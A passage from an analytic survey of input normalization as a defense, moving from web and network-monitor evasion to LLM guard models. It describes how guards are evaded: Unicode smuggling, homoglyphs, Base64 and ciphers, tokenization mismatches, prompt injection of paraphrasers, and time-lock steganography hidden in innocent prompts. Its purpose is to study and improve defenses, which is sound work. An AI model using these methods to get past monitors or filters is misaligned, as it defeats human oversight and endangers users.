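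These standards leave open which normalization to use. CMU SEI considers NFKC the most suitable form for checking input in many cases. But the Unicode Consortium notes that NFKC loses information and recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers. For example, turning 2⁵ into 25 is harmless in a user name but would change the value in a mathematics textbook. An application that accepts general text may therefore have to choose between checking input thoroughly and preserving exactly what the user wrote.

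### When the checker and the receiver read differently

The problem is harder when the check and the later use happen on different machines. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied intrusion detection systems, which search copies of network traffic for signs of an attack. Data travels in packets, and the monitor has to put them together just as the receiving computer will.

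Suppose the monitor is looking for the word "door", and the sender puts each letter in its own packet. If the sender adds an "X" in a faulty packet that the monitor accepts and the receiver discards, the monitor reads "doXor" while the receiver reads "door". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. In the opposite case, evasion, the monitor discards a packet that the receiver accepts, so the monitor might read only "dor". Making the monitor stricter prevents some insertions but allows more evasions, so no general level of strictness solves the problem, and the monitor has to accept and discard the same packets as the receiver.

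A network monitor often can't tell how the system it protects will read a packet. When two pieces of a packet overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux kept the newer data in some cases. A monitor that didn't know which system it was protecting couldn't determine which data that system would keep. All four popular commercial products that Ptacek and Newsham tested were vulnerable to both insertion and evasion.

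Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity instead of trying to guess how the receiver will read the traffic. They put a normalizer in the path of incoming traffic, ahead of both the monitor and the receiver, to rewrite ambiguous packets so that only one reading is possible. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists more than 70 such corrections. It also explains that a monitor can't simply treat strange traffic as an attack, because ordinary networks carry a good deal of it that is harmless.

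Like NFKC, packet normalization removes differences that some legitimate users need. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many steps it can travel, and a packet with a low counter may pass the monitor but expire before it reaches the receiver. The normalizer can raise the counter, but *Network Intrusion Detection* notes that this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low counters.

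### Flaws in 2025 and 2026

Modern websites pass each request through many components, which may come from different companies. Barnett and Barnett (2025), in *Lost In Translation*, compare this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes between players. Their follow-up post, also called *Lost in Translation* (2026), reports that attackers are using Unicode normalization to get past web application firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a website.

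Lists of newly discovered flaws support this. Radical Notion's *CWE-180*, a page in a vulnerability database, attributes 45 flaws to checking before normalizing, 39 of them from 2026 and three from 2025. Radical Notion's *CWE-174* lists ten caused by double decoding, all from 2026. One of the most recent, from November, is in @fastify/express, a component for building web servers. Differences in how it decoded and normalized addresses let requests bypass code that was supposed to run for certain paths. CVELogic's *CWE-180* includes a June 2026 flaw in Kestra, a program for automating tasks, which checked file paths for ".." before converting Windows notation in them. This closely resembles the mistake in MITRE's example.

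The counts don't show that the problem is growing. The database has no double-decoding flaws from before 2026, although CERT/CC described one in 2001, so it clearly misses many older cases or classifies them differently. But the individual flaws show that developers still make the mistake more than 25 years after the IIS case.

### Four conditions

Normalizing input before checking it works when four conditions hold:

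1. The developer has a complete list of the encodings and conversions that later components may apply. The apostrophe filter failed because the web server applied a conversion that the filter didn't account for.
2. Each encoding has a specified decoder, which gives one definite result for valid input and rejects everything else. Without this, the same bytes can have different meanings. The anonymous post that led rain forest puppy to the IIS flaw used a byte sequence that worked on about a dozen servers with foreign character sets, but not on the few American ones tested.
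3. The application uses exactly the string that it checked. Double decoding breaks this condition, and so does any later step that deletes or replaces characters.
4. A check can recognize the danger in the normalized string. This is easy for a file path, which either begins with "/safe_dir/" or doesn't. Other checks need to know what the input is for. MITRE gives the example of the word "boat" in a field that should contain a color. It has no unusual characters and nothing to decode, so normalization leaves it as it is, and only a rule about colors can reject it.

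## How much does normalizing input protect a language model?

Developers of language-model applications have borrowed the web practice of normalizing input before checking it, but their input comes in more forms. Some normalization methods, such as deleting invisible characters, follow a fixed rule. Others, such as translating a message into English, require interpretation and can get the meaning wrong.

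### Which model receives the normalized text?

In a guard-only design, the guard model checks a normalized copy of the input and the main model receives the original. In a full-replacement design, both models receive the normalized text.

The guard-only design does little harm to the user's text. If normalization turns "résumé" into "resume", the guard can probably still judge the message, and the main model still sees the accents. But the guard has not checked the exact text that the main model reads, so a harmful request may get through if the main model can read an encoding that the normalizer missed. Full replacement removes this mismatch, but it passes all of the normalizer's mistakes to the main model.

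The documentation of translit, a software library for converting text between scripts, recommends the guard-only design. It tells developers to check the normalized copy against their policy and not to rewrite prompts for a model that already reads the original script. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes a third arrangement, in which the guard inspects both the original and the normalized text and raises an alert if normalization removed control or formatting characters. The paper does not measure how often such alerts would be false.

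### Invisible characters and Unicode variants

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes how a filter that deletes invisible characters in a single pass can leave new ones behind. The programming language Java stores each invisible tag character as two halves. If a message contains two first halves followed by two second halves, Java reads the middle pair as a tag character, and the filter deletes it. The outer halves then join to form a new tag character, which the filter misses because it has already passed that point. AWS recommends repeating the deletion until nothing changes and also removing unpaired halves. An application can instead block any message that contains tag characters.

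NFKC converts full-width characters and Unicode's decorative mathematical alphabets into ordinary characters. *Stringalign* (2026) shows it turning an ornate mathematical "T" into an ordinary one. NFKC would therefore turn the mathematical bold letters that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used in their refusal tests back into plain letters.

Some of the best measurements of this kind of cleaning come from tests of AI-text detectors, which judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) inserted zero-width characters into documents and then cleaned them. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC normalization also changed characters that were in the originals. One detector wrongly attributed 98.5% of the altered human-written documents to a machine before cleaning and 1.0% after.

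These documents were in English, which has little use for zero-width characters, but some other languages need them. Persian spelling uses a zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters within a word from connecting, for instance after the prefix in the verb for "I want". Sinhala, an Indic script, uses a zero-width joiner to combine letters, as in the "Sri" of Sri Lanka. The same joiner links the parts of many emoji. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, deletes all Unicode format characters during preprocessing, including the joiner and the non-joiner.

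A gentler filter might delete all tag characters but delete zero-width characters only when several occur in a row. Ordinary Persian text rarely needs two in a row, whereas the binary method that Graves tested uses eight for each hidden letter. This filter would still miss single zero-width characters inserted between visible letters.

### Look-alike letters

NFKC doesn't convert homoglyphs from different alphabets, so developers need a separate table that maps each one to the letter it resembles. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compares a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters. The short table restored only 31% of the homoglyph documents exactly, largely because it lacked one Cyrillic letter that looks like a capital "I". But the cleaned documents were nearly identical to the originals, and the detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their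 normal detection rate.

The full list reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it didn't improve detection. It also rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, while the short table rewrote 3%. Four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human writing as machine-written with the full list, but none did with the short table. A longer table isn't always safer, because it also merges characters that people use legitimately.

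The damage from normalization is most obvious in text meant to be in a non-Latin alphabet. For example, translit's guard settings turn "Москва", Russian for Moscow, into a useless mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters.

| Harmless text | Normalization step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji of the English flag | Delete tag characters | A plain black flag |
| Emoji of a woman astronaut | Delete zero-width joiners | A woman and a rocket |
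| Persian for "I want" | Delete zero-width non-joiners | A misspelled word |
| Москва | Map look-alikes to Latin letters | mocĸвa |
| gpt-4o | Replace 4 with "a" | gpt-ao |
| Room 101 | Replace 1 with "l" and 0 with "o" | Room lol |

The last two rows show why translit doesn't undo leetspeak. Digits are common in ordinary text, such as prices, dates and product names, and a fixed table can't separate these from digits that stand for letters. So translit also leaves "0p3n th3 blu3 d00r" unchanged.

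In the template control by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the request is in ordinary letters inside the attack template. A main model would receive the same input after a perfect homoglyph mapping, so the control gives an idea of how much mapping could help. Qwen kept nearly all of its harm gap in the control, so mapping the letters back would undo most of its loss. Llama would recover little, because most of its loss came from the words around the request, which this kind of normalization doesn't change.

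### Base64 and simple ciphers

Base64 consists of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so character-level cleaning has no effect on it. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) caught instructions written with homoglyphs, zero-width characters or full-width letters without a decoding step, but it needed one for Base64 and the percent codes of web addresses. The researchers did not test encodings inside other encodings, which would require decoding and scanning repeatedly until no further layer appeared.

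A program first has to find the encoded text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a rule that looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, decodes them and labels the result "DECODED" for the classifier. Taken literally, this rule matches the word "door". Decoding "door" produces the bytes 118, 138 and 43, which aren't valid UTF-8, so a stricter program could reject the result and leave the word unchanged.

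That check doesn't exclude every harmless use of encoding. Programmers use Base64 to store small images in web pages, and email programs use it for attachments. If a user asks for help with such a page, replacing the Base64 with its decoded content could break the code. A guard-only design avoids this because only the guard sees the decoded copy.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, tested decoding messages for a guard model, LlamaGuard. Their program first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries Caesar cipher shifts to find one that produces English. They also fine-tuned LlamaGuard on examples of the attacks. They made ten versions of each of 1,879 harmful requests, one for each attack. Three of the attacks changed the input form.

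| Form | Caught by LlamaGuard | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Decoding can't account for all of this improvement. LlamaGuard caught only 81.64% of the original requests in plain text, so perfect decoding alone would probably not raise the Base64 figure to 98.74%. The rest presumably came from the fine-tuning.

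Yang and colleagues also measured the two parts separately. LlamaGuard alone caught 57.65% across all ten attacks, and adding only the decoding layer raised this to 76.23%. If the layer made no difference to the other seven attacks, it must have raised the average on the three changed forms by about 62 points, from 13% to about 75%, which is fairly close to LlamaGuard's plain-text rate. By that estimate, decoding recovers most of the detection that LlamaGuard loses on changed forms that the developers anticipated.

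Fine-tuning without decoding reached 92.31%, and adding decoding raised this to 94.05%. But the training examples and the test used the same ten attacks, which favors fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the system's performance on unfamiliar encodings is unknown.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) shows how large that difference can be, in a test of guards on outgoing text. GPT-4o had access to a secret, and injected instructions tried to make it send the secret out in various encodings. With no guard, it leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials. A guard that searched for the exact secret reduced this only to 50.0%. A second guard decoded Base64, hexadecimal and reversed text before searching, and it stopped every leak in those encodings. When the researchers switched to ROT13, which this guard did not decode, the secret leaked every time.

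An application can also detect encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan count the characters per token, because tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into small pieces. In their example, a passage from the "I have a dream" speech has about 4.8 characters per token in English and 2.1 in the Caesar cipher. Their thresholds average between 2.69 and 2.92 for the four models they list, so the filter would flag the enciphered version. The filter needs no key and can work on a new cipher, but it only shows that the text is unusual. The application still has to decide whether to block the message or examine it further. A language that the tokenizer splits finely, such as Amharic, might also fall below a threshold set for English.

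### The figures from the 2024 competition

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis (Maloyan, 2026), states that input normalization neutralizes three of its four classes of successful attacks from a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference. Defenders had to stop a model from revealing a secret in its system prompt, and attackers tried to extract it. The three classes are requests written as code, characters given as numbers, and words split into pieces. The fourth is stories that make the request seem legitimate. The thesis also reports that a three-layer defense reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%.

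These two statements do not show that normalization caused the drop. The three layers were instructions in the system prompt, a filter written in Python and a filter that used a language model. Maloyan gives no separate result for normalization and does not break the drop down by layer. The statement about three of the four classes is based on matching each class with a suitable countermeasure, not on a measurement.

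The earlier sources don't supply one either. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) describes the attacks and the team's own entry in the competition, with its scores and rankings, but does not report a drop from 90%. The organizers' account, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), says that a filter could read the user's message but could change only the model's output. So no team could have given the model a normalized version of the user's message.

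Normalizing the input would also have missed some of the thesis's own examples, because the secret was disguised in the answer. GPT-3.5 gave it away as a list of character codes, and Llama 2 as a list of separate letters. A defense would have had to normalize the output to catch these. One of the three winning defenses did search the output for Base64 and hexadecimal versions of the secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that attackers got past all 44 accepted defenses at least once. The attacks succeeded in 4% of the 137,063 conversations, but many of the others were exploratory attempts, so this rate is not comparable with the 15% to 25% in the thesis.

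### Splitting text into different tokens

Retokenization changes how the tokenizer groups characters without changing the characters themselves. It is the reverse of normalization, since it replaces the standard tokens with unusual ones. It should help if an attack depends on an exact sequence of tokens and ordinary text doesn't.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a defense that randomly skips some of the merges a tokenizer would normally make, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing" (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023)). They tested it against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent gibberish that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to a request. Skipping 40% of the merges worked best for two small models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and made the attack less successful, but it made no difference for a third,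 Falcon. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and Vicuna's win rate on a standard test fell from 54.4% to 47.6%.

A more serious problem was that the unusual tokens made the models more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse requests with normal tokenization and were worse at refusing the same words split differently. This fits mismatched generalization well, because neither the characters nor the meaning had changed. It also means that a defense can create a form of input that safety training doesn't cover.

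### Translating into English

Whether translation helps a guard depends on how well the guard already handles the original language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for several guard models on untranslated toxic prompts. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most toxic text and most of its warnings are correct.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Arabic |
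|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 17.3 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 59.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 88.4 |

Translating Arabic input into English could raise WildGuard's score a great deal. Perfect translation could raise Qwen3Guard's score by at most about 4 points, to its English level, and an ordinary translator's errors might lower the score by more than that.

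*Translate, then Detect* (Meta, 2025) tested translation on posts and comments in 17 languages, which people had labeled as toxic or harmless. Translating the text into English before classifying it gave better results than using a classifier trained on a different kind of data in 13 of 16 languages. It did better than a classifier trained on matching data in only three of the seven languages where one existed.

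The comparison of 16 languages used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which favored translation because it had more combinations to choose from. With one classifier fixed for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages. The test covered insults and hate speech, so the results may differ for requests for dangerous help.

Translation helped more in languages with more text online and better translators. It therefore helps least in languages such as Amharic, where guards are also likely to be weak. Some language models used as translators also refused to translate toxic text. Training a model further on translation reduced these refusals but made detection worse in some low-resource languages.

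Translation can also remove the harm from a request before it reaches the guard, as happened to MultiJail's question about hot-wiring a car. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors have become uncommon. An audit of 296 harmful requests, translated by recent OpenAI models, found that the harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of cases in four lower-resource languages. However, those requests were translated from English, whereas a guard needs translation into English. They were also clean written English, whereas users mix languages and misspell words. Marx and Dunaiski translated conversations back into English to classify them, and warn that this may have distorted the meaning.

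### Paraphrasing and decoding with a model

Asking a language model to rewrite the input is the most flexible method, since it needs no list of encodings. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each request before the main model received it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Suffix attack | Suffix attack, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
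| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca answered nearly all harmful requests even without an attack, so paraphrasing could restore few refusals. It improved slightly because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% to 15%. Occasionally GPT-3.5 answered a question instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna responded to that answer by thanking the user for the information.

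The attackers in that main test did not know about the paraphraser. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, examined what happens when they do. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters never to write the word "purple", a rule that makes failures unambiguous, and added a paraphraser. The defense stopped almost 100% of standard suffix attacks.

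Kim and colleagues then wrote prompts that also gave instructions to the paraphraser, so that it copied the suffix instead of rewriting it. The defense now held in only 10.2%, 37.5% and 17.9% of cases. They had full access to the models, which most attackers don't have, but the weakness doesn't depend on that access. A paraphraser is a language model reading text from an attacker, so it is open to prompt injection too. A Unicode table isn't, because it doesn't follow instructions.

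These models are now old, and a current paraphraser would probably be harder to manipulate. It would also be better at reading ciphers, and so more useful as a decoder. But a decoder may guess, as GPT-4o did in tests by Handa and colleagues, and give the guard a fluent but wrong version. It may also refuse to decipher harmful text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes seemed to do in tests by Maskey and colleagues. An application that treats all undecoded text as harmless would then let through requests that the decoder refused because they were harmful.

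Paraphrasing can also erase the features a classifier relies on. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, an AI-text detector separated human from machine writing with an AUC of 0.95. When the researchers paraphrased each document five times and ran the detector on those versions, the AUC fell to 0.81, because the paraphraser had replaced the original style with its own. A guard model detects harmful meaning, which paraphrasing should preserve better than style, so its performance would probably drop less.

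### Testing false alarms in the same form

Yang and colleagues report that their full system wrongly flagged 1.12% of 2,000 harmless requests in plain English, compared with 0.13% for LlamaGuard alone. They acknowledge that harmless encoded or non-English messages could set off the decoding layer, and that they did not measure how often.

This omission matters because every example in the guard's fine-tuning data was an attack labeled "unsafe". A guard trained on Base64 only in harmful examples may learn to flag messages just because they contain Base64. It would catch every Base64 attack in the test and do equally well on harmless plain English, so neither result would reveal the mistake.

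A guard's average false alarm rate over real traffic can hide a high rate on encoded messages. If 100 of every 100,000 harmless messages contain Base64, and the guard flags only those 100, its overall false alarm rate is 0.1%, but its rate on harmless Base64 messages is 100%. The average can also hide a high rate for a small group of Persian or Yoruba speakers on a mostly English service.

Some developers now include matched harmful and harmless examples in their data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs a Base64 message that asks the model to ignore its instructions with one that says "Hello World". It also pairs words that contain stray digits with an ordinary order number, A7B3D. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translates harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones into each of its target languages.

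To test a normalizer, researchers could send such pairs through the guard with normalization on and off. If the guard flags harmless messages only when normalization is on, the normalizer is damaging them. If it flags them either way, it is probably reacting to something else, and a better decoder won't help. In a full-replacement design, researchers would also have to check the main model's answers, because a message can pass the guard and still reach the model with a broken word or a wrong number.

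## Where does the comparison with web security fail?

Normalization works on the web when developers know every conversion that later components may apply, each encoding has a specified decoder, the application uses exactly the string it checked, and a check can recognize the danger in that string. Language models make all four conditions harder to meet, some more than others.

### An endless list of encodings

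A web server applies a fixed set of conversions, which its developers can find in its code. A language model can apply any rule that it learned in training or that a user explains in the prompt. Letter substitution alone gives 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible ciphers, and models have learned random ones from a few examples.

Models can read some codes that nobody has taught them. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, rewrote the instruction "say abracadabra" in characters from distant parts of Unicode, such as Byzantine musical symbols. He produced 4,342 versions by keeping the last eight binary digits of each letter's code and changing the digits before them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 301 of them without a hint, and about 1,300 when the word "decipher" came first. Erziev speculates that tokenizers are partly responsible, because they break rare characters into bytes that still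 follow a simple letter-for-letter pattern.

Testing one model doesn't tell a developer which codes another model can read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 93 of the versions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 36 of those 93. Some of the misses may be due to chance, since each model had one try per version. A normalizer could reverse all 4,342 versions with one formula, but only after someone had discovered that models can read them.

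An incomplete list is still useful, because most attackers probably copy known methods, and a decoder for the common encodings stops those with little effort. Some detectors don't need a list. Zychlinski and Kainan's filter, which counts characters per token, distinguished English prompts from five encoded versions with over 99% accuracy. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, and a sliding window can find an encoded passage inside ordinary text. They appear to have set the thresholds on the same prompts they tested, which would make the figures slightly too high. An unfamiliar letter cipher would probably trigger the filter too, but a code that replaces words with other ordinary words would not.

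The model itself may also refuse harmful requests in some codes that the list misses. When Erziev sent GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet harmful requests in codes they could read, the encoding alone was not enough to get past their refusals. The successful attacks added other jailbreak instructions.

### Two readers of the same string

The UTF-8 standard specifies what every valid sequence of bytes means, but no standard specifies how a language model interprets misspelled, enciphered or mixed text. A guard model interprets such text in its own way, so developers face the problem that Ptacek and Newsham found in network monitors, where the checker and the receiver interpret the same data differently.

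The difference can begin with the tokenizer. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) examined Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model that screens text for prompt injections. Its tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, removes all the spaces, and then uses the Unigram method to find the most probable way to divide the remaining characters into pieces from its vocabulary. Most popular open models use byte-pair encoding instead and keep the spaces.

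This can go wrong with a sentence like "the key is now here". Without spaces it becomes "thekeyisnowhere", which a tokenizer could divide into "the key is nowhere", while the main model would still receive "now here".

Chester found wordings that Prompt Guard 2 split into unrelated fragments but that Qwen 2.5, which uses byte-pair encoding, interpreted as instructions. The guard rated one instruction 99.7% likely to be an attack, but it rated a shortened version with a few words spelled differently 98.9% likely to be safe.

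Normalization contributed to this failure because the guard removed the spaces from its own copy of the text, while the main model received the original. Secure-coding standards address this mistake by requiring programs to pass the normalized string to the next component. That would be a poor solution here because the assistant would receive text without spaces.

The evidence comes from one guard, and Chester did not measure how often such wordings succeed. Tools could show which pieces of text determined the guard's verdict, but not how the main models interpreted the same text, so there is no reliable formula for writing instructions that the guard misses and the main model follows. The guard's size may matter as much as its tokenizer, because it has 86 million parameters and a model thousands of times larger is better at reconstructing damaged words.

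Developers can repair part of the problem by giving the guard the main model's tokenizer and the same text. Both would then receive identical tokens but might still interpret them differently. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) give the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer divides into "p" and "enguin". Models trained with only one division of each word can still interpret others, such as "peng" and "uin". They also found that unusual divisions can get harmful requests past safety training. As Chester points out, someone using an ordinary web service can send only text and cannot choose the tokens. But the paper's results show that a model can interpret token sequences that were not in its training, and a smaller guard may be less able to do so.

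Engineers can test which of two overlapping network packets a computer keeps and write down the rule, but no short rule describes what a language model can read. The guard that most closely matches the main model would be a second copy of it, which would cost about as much to run.

### Decoding after the check

If an application gives the model the normalized text, the model receives exactly the string that the guard approved. But an assistant with tools may then transform that string again. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described how a user could give such an assistant an enciphered message, a program for deciphering it and another for enciphering the answer. The attack on Grok in 2026 used the same idea with strong encryption.

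This resembles the double-decoding flaw in Microsoft's web server. But an assistant can't follow MITRE's advice never to decode the same input twice, because users often ask it to unpack files, convert data or read encoded web pages.

The application could instead treat every tool result as new input, and normalize and check it before passing it to the model. This would restore the condition for anything that a tool decodes, because the decoded text is a string that a guard can read. Checking every tool result would also add delay and false alarms.

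Text that the model decodes by itself is harder to check. A capable model can answer a Base64 question without writing out the decoded question, which leaves no intermediate string to normalize. A developer then has to rely on the model's training or on checks of its answer.

### Harm that the text doesn't reveal

A check on a file path only has to look at the path's form. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a program can enforce some rules about form without any mistakes. For example, it can enforce a list of banned phrases by reading through the text once. Most safety policies for language models concern what a text means or what it will cause, which is much harder to determine.

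The same words can be safe in one application and dangerous in another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang compare a chatbot that can only generate text to an agent that can write to a database. "Delete the old records" does nothing when sent to the chatbot but may destroy data when sent to the agent. With prompt injection, the danger depends on who wrote the text. A normalizer can decode the Base64 version of "Open the blue door" into English, but the English sentence doesn't show whether it came from the homeowner or a stranger.

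An attacker can also split a harmful request into several harmless ones, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Someone planning a burglary might ask in separate conversations when a museum closes, which door the staff use and when the guards change shifts. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing to block. The attacker must know how to combine the answers, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not always know this. They still consider defending against the method futile in most cases, because a filter lacks the context of the wider plan.

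An application can supply some of the missing context. It can identify which tools the model can use and which text came from the user, and it can compare requests from the same account over time. These measures may help a great deal, but they give the guard more information rather than change the form of the text. Web developers have the same difficulty when a check depends on what the input is for, as in MITRE's example of "boat" in a field for colors.

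### Why a filter of meaning can't be complete

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter of a model's outputs can't be both useful and complete under three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, any reversible rewriting of it is forbidden too, as long as the recipient can undo the rewriting.
- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes.
- The filter judges the output alone and doesn't know which rewritings the user can undo.

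The proof starts with a filter that forbids text A and permits text B. A reversible rule can swap A and B and leave everything else unchanged. If the user asks the model to apply this rule to its answer, the model may output B in place of A, and the user can turn B back into A. By the first assumption, the filter must then forbid B. The same argument works for every other permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything. The result holds even when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice.

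In the proof, "The door is blue" could stand for any forbidden answer. But the rule that swaps the two has to contain the forbidden answer, so a user who can write the rule already knows the answer. A real attacker needs a general rule, such as encryption, that works on text the attacker hasn't seen. A filter could block encrypted text because it looks random.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that avoids this difficulty. If the filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the user can treat them as 1 and 0 and ask for the forbidden answer one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 100-character answer would take 800 conversations. The attack would work only if the model used exactly the same answer every time and any filter on the inputs missed all 800 strange requests.

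Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result covers only outputs, not inputs or filters that examine the prompt and the output together. For inputs they rely on Rice's theorem, an older result which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has some given property. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can correctly judge every prompt by what the program in it would do. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory and doesn't technically apply to real ones. The theorem limits antivirus software in the same way, and people still find that software useful.

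### Why a weak filter can miss harmful prompts

A second result does concern inputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. This is normal, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. They published a revised version as a conference paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

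The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind starts with a number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q. The solver has to take a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, so they can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

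For example, let p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. Then n = 35 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 24. The solver has to do a million squarings. The maker works out that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24, so the solution is 2^16 mod 35. Computing this takes four squarings, and the result is also 16. With numbers this small, the solver would soon notice a repeating pattern, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

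An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. If t is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. A filter could still block the puzzle because it looks like a string of random digits, so in the proof the attacker hides the puzzle inside an ordinary sentence.

A language model uses random numbers to choose between possible next words. The attacker generates an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem, in the same way, but replaces the random numbers with the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. A model that has the method can work backwards from the choice of words to the digits, solve the puzzle and recover the request. The digits look random to a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any innocent prompt generated with random numbers.

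According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The source has to be varied because hiding a message requires many possible wordings. The filter must let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could stop the attack by blocking everything.

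Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents this as a limit on every system with an external filter. The theorem is narrower, because the model in the proof is built to look for puzzles hidden in a prompt's wording, solve them and obey the result. Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior may be contrived, but say cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. They also argue that an outside regulator's filter would have to work for any model, since the regulator may not know how a given model works internally. That is a good argument against trusting a filter on a model from an unknown source, but it is weaker for a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think it solves hidden puzzles.

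Simpler versions of the gap already exist in practice. Ball and colleagues and Quanta Magazine both describe tests in which enciphered requests passed guards that couldn't decode them and reached commercial models that could. The cipher is visible in these attacks, so a guard can at least detect that it can't decode the text.

The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues ask how developers would align such a filter, and why they wouldn't use it in place of the model if they could. But a second copy of the model might still be useful as a guard, since it has only one question to answer and doesn't have to obey the user. They also prove versions of the theorem for more powerful filters, but these assume a model that shares a secret key with attackers or publishes a key for them to use, and nobody would knowingly deploy such a model.

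Another extension applies to normalization because it covers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The hidden message survives if the filter makes only certain kinds of edits and some watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) survives the same edits. No known watermark provably survives every edit that preserves meaning, so the extension doesn't rule out that a thorough paraphraser could destroy the hidden digits by choosing new words.

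The revised paper concludes that developers have to devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, which is more than the theorem proves. The theorem shows that a filter using far fewer resources can't be guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks such a filter would stop.

### What partial protection is worth

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect guard exists only when some algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the policy. Otherwise, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, but a guard can still have a tiny average error rate if its mistakes all involve texts that almost never occur. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find. These findings don't contradict the result by Glukhov and colleagues, because Amer and colleagues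 treat the set of forbidden texts as fixed, while Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the recipient can decode.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers go looking for the mistakes. If attackers make up a share α of a model's uses, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

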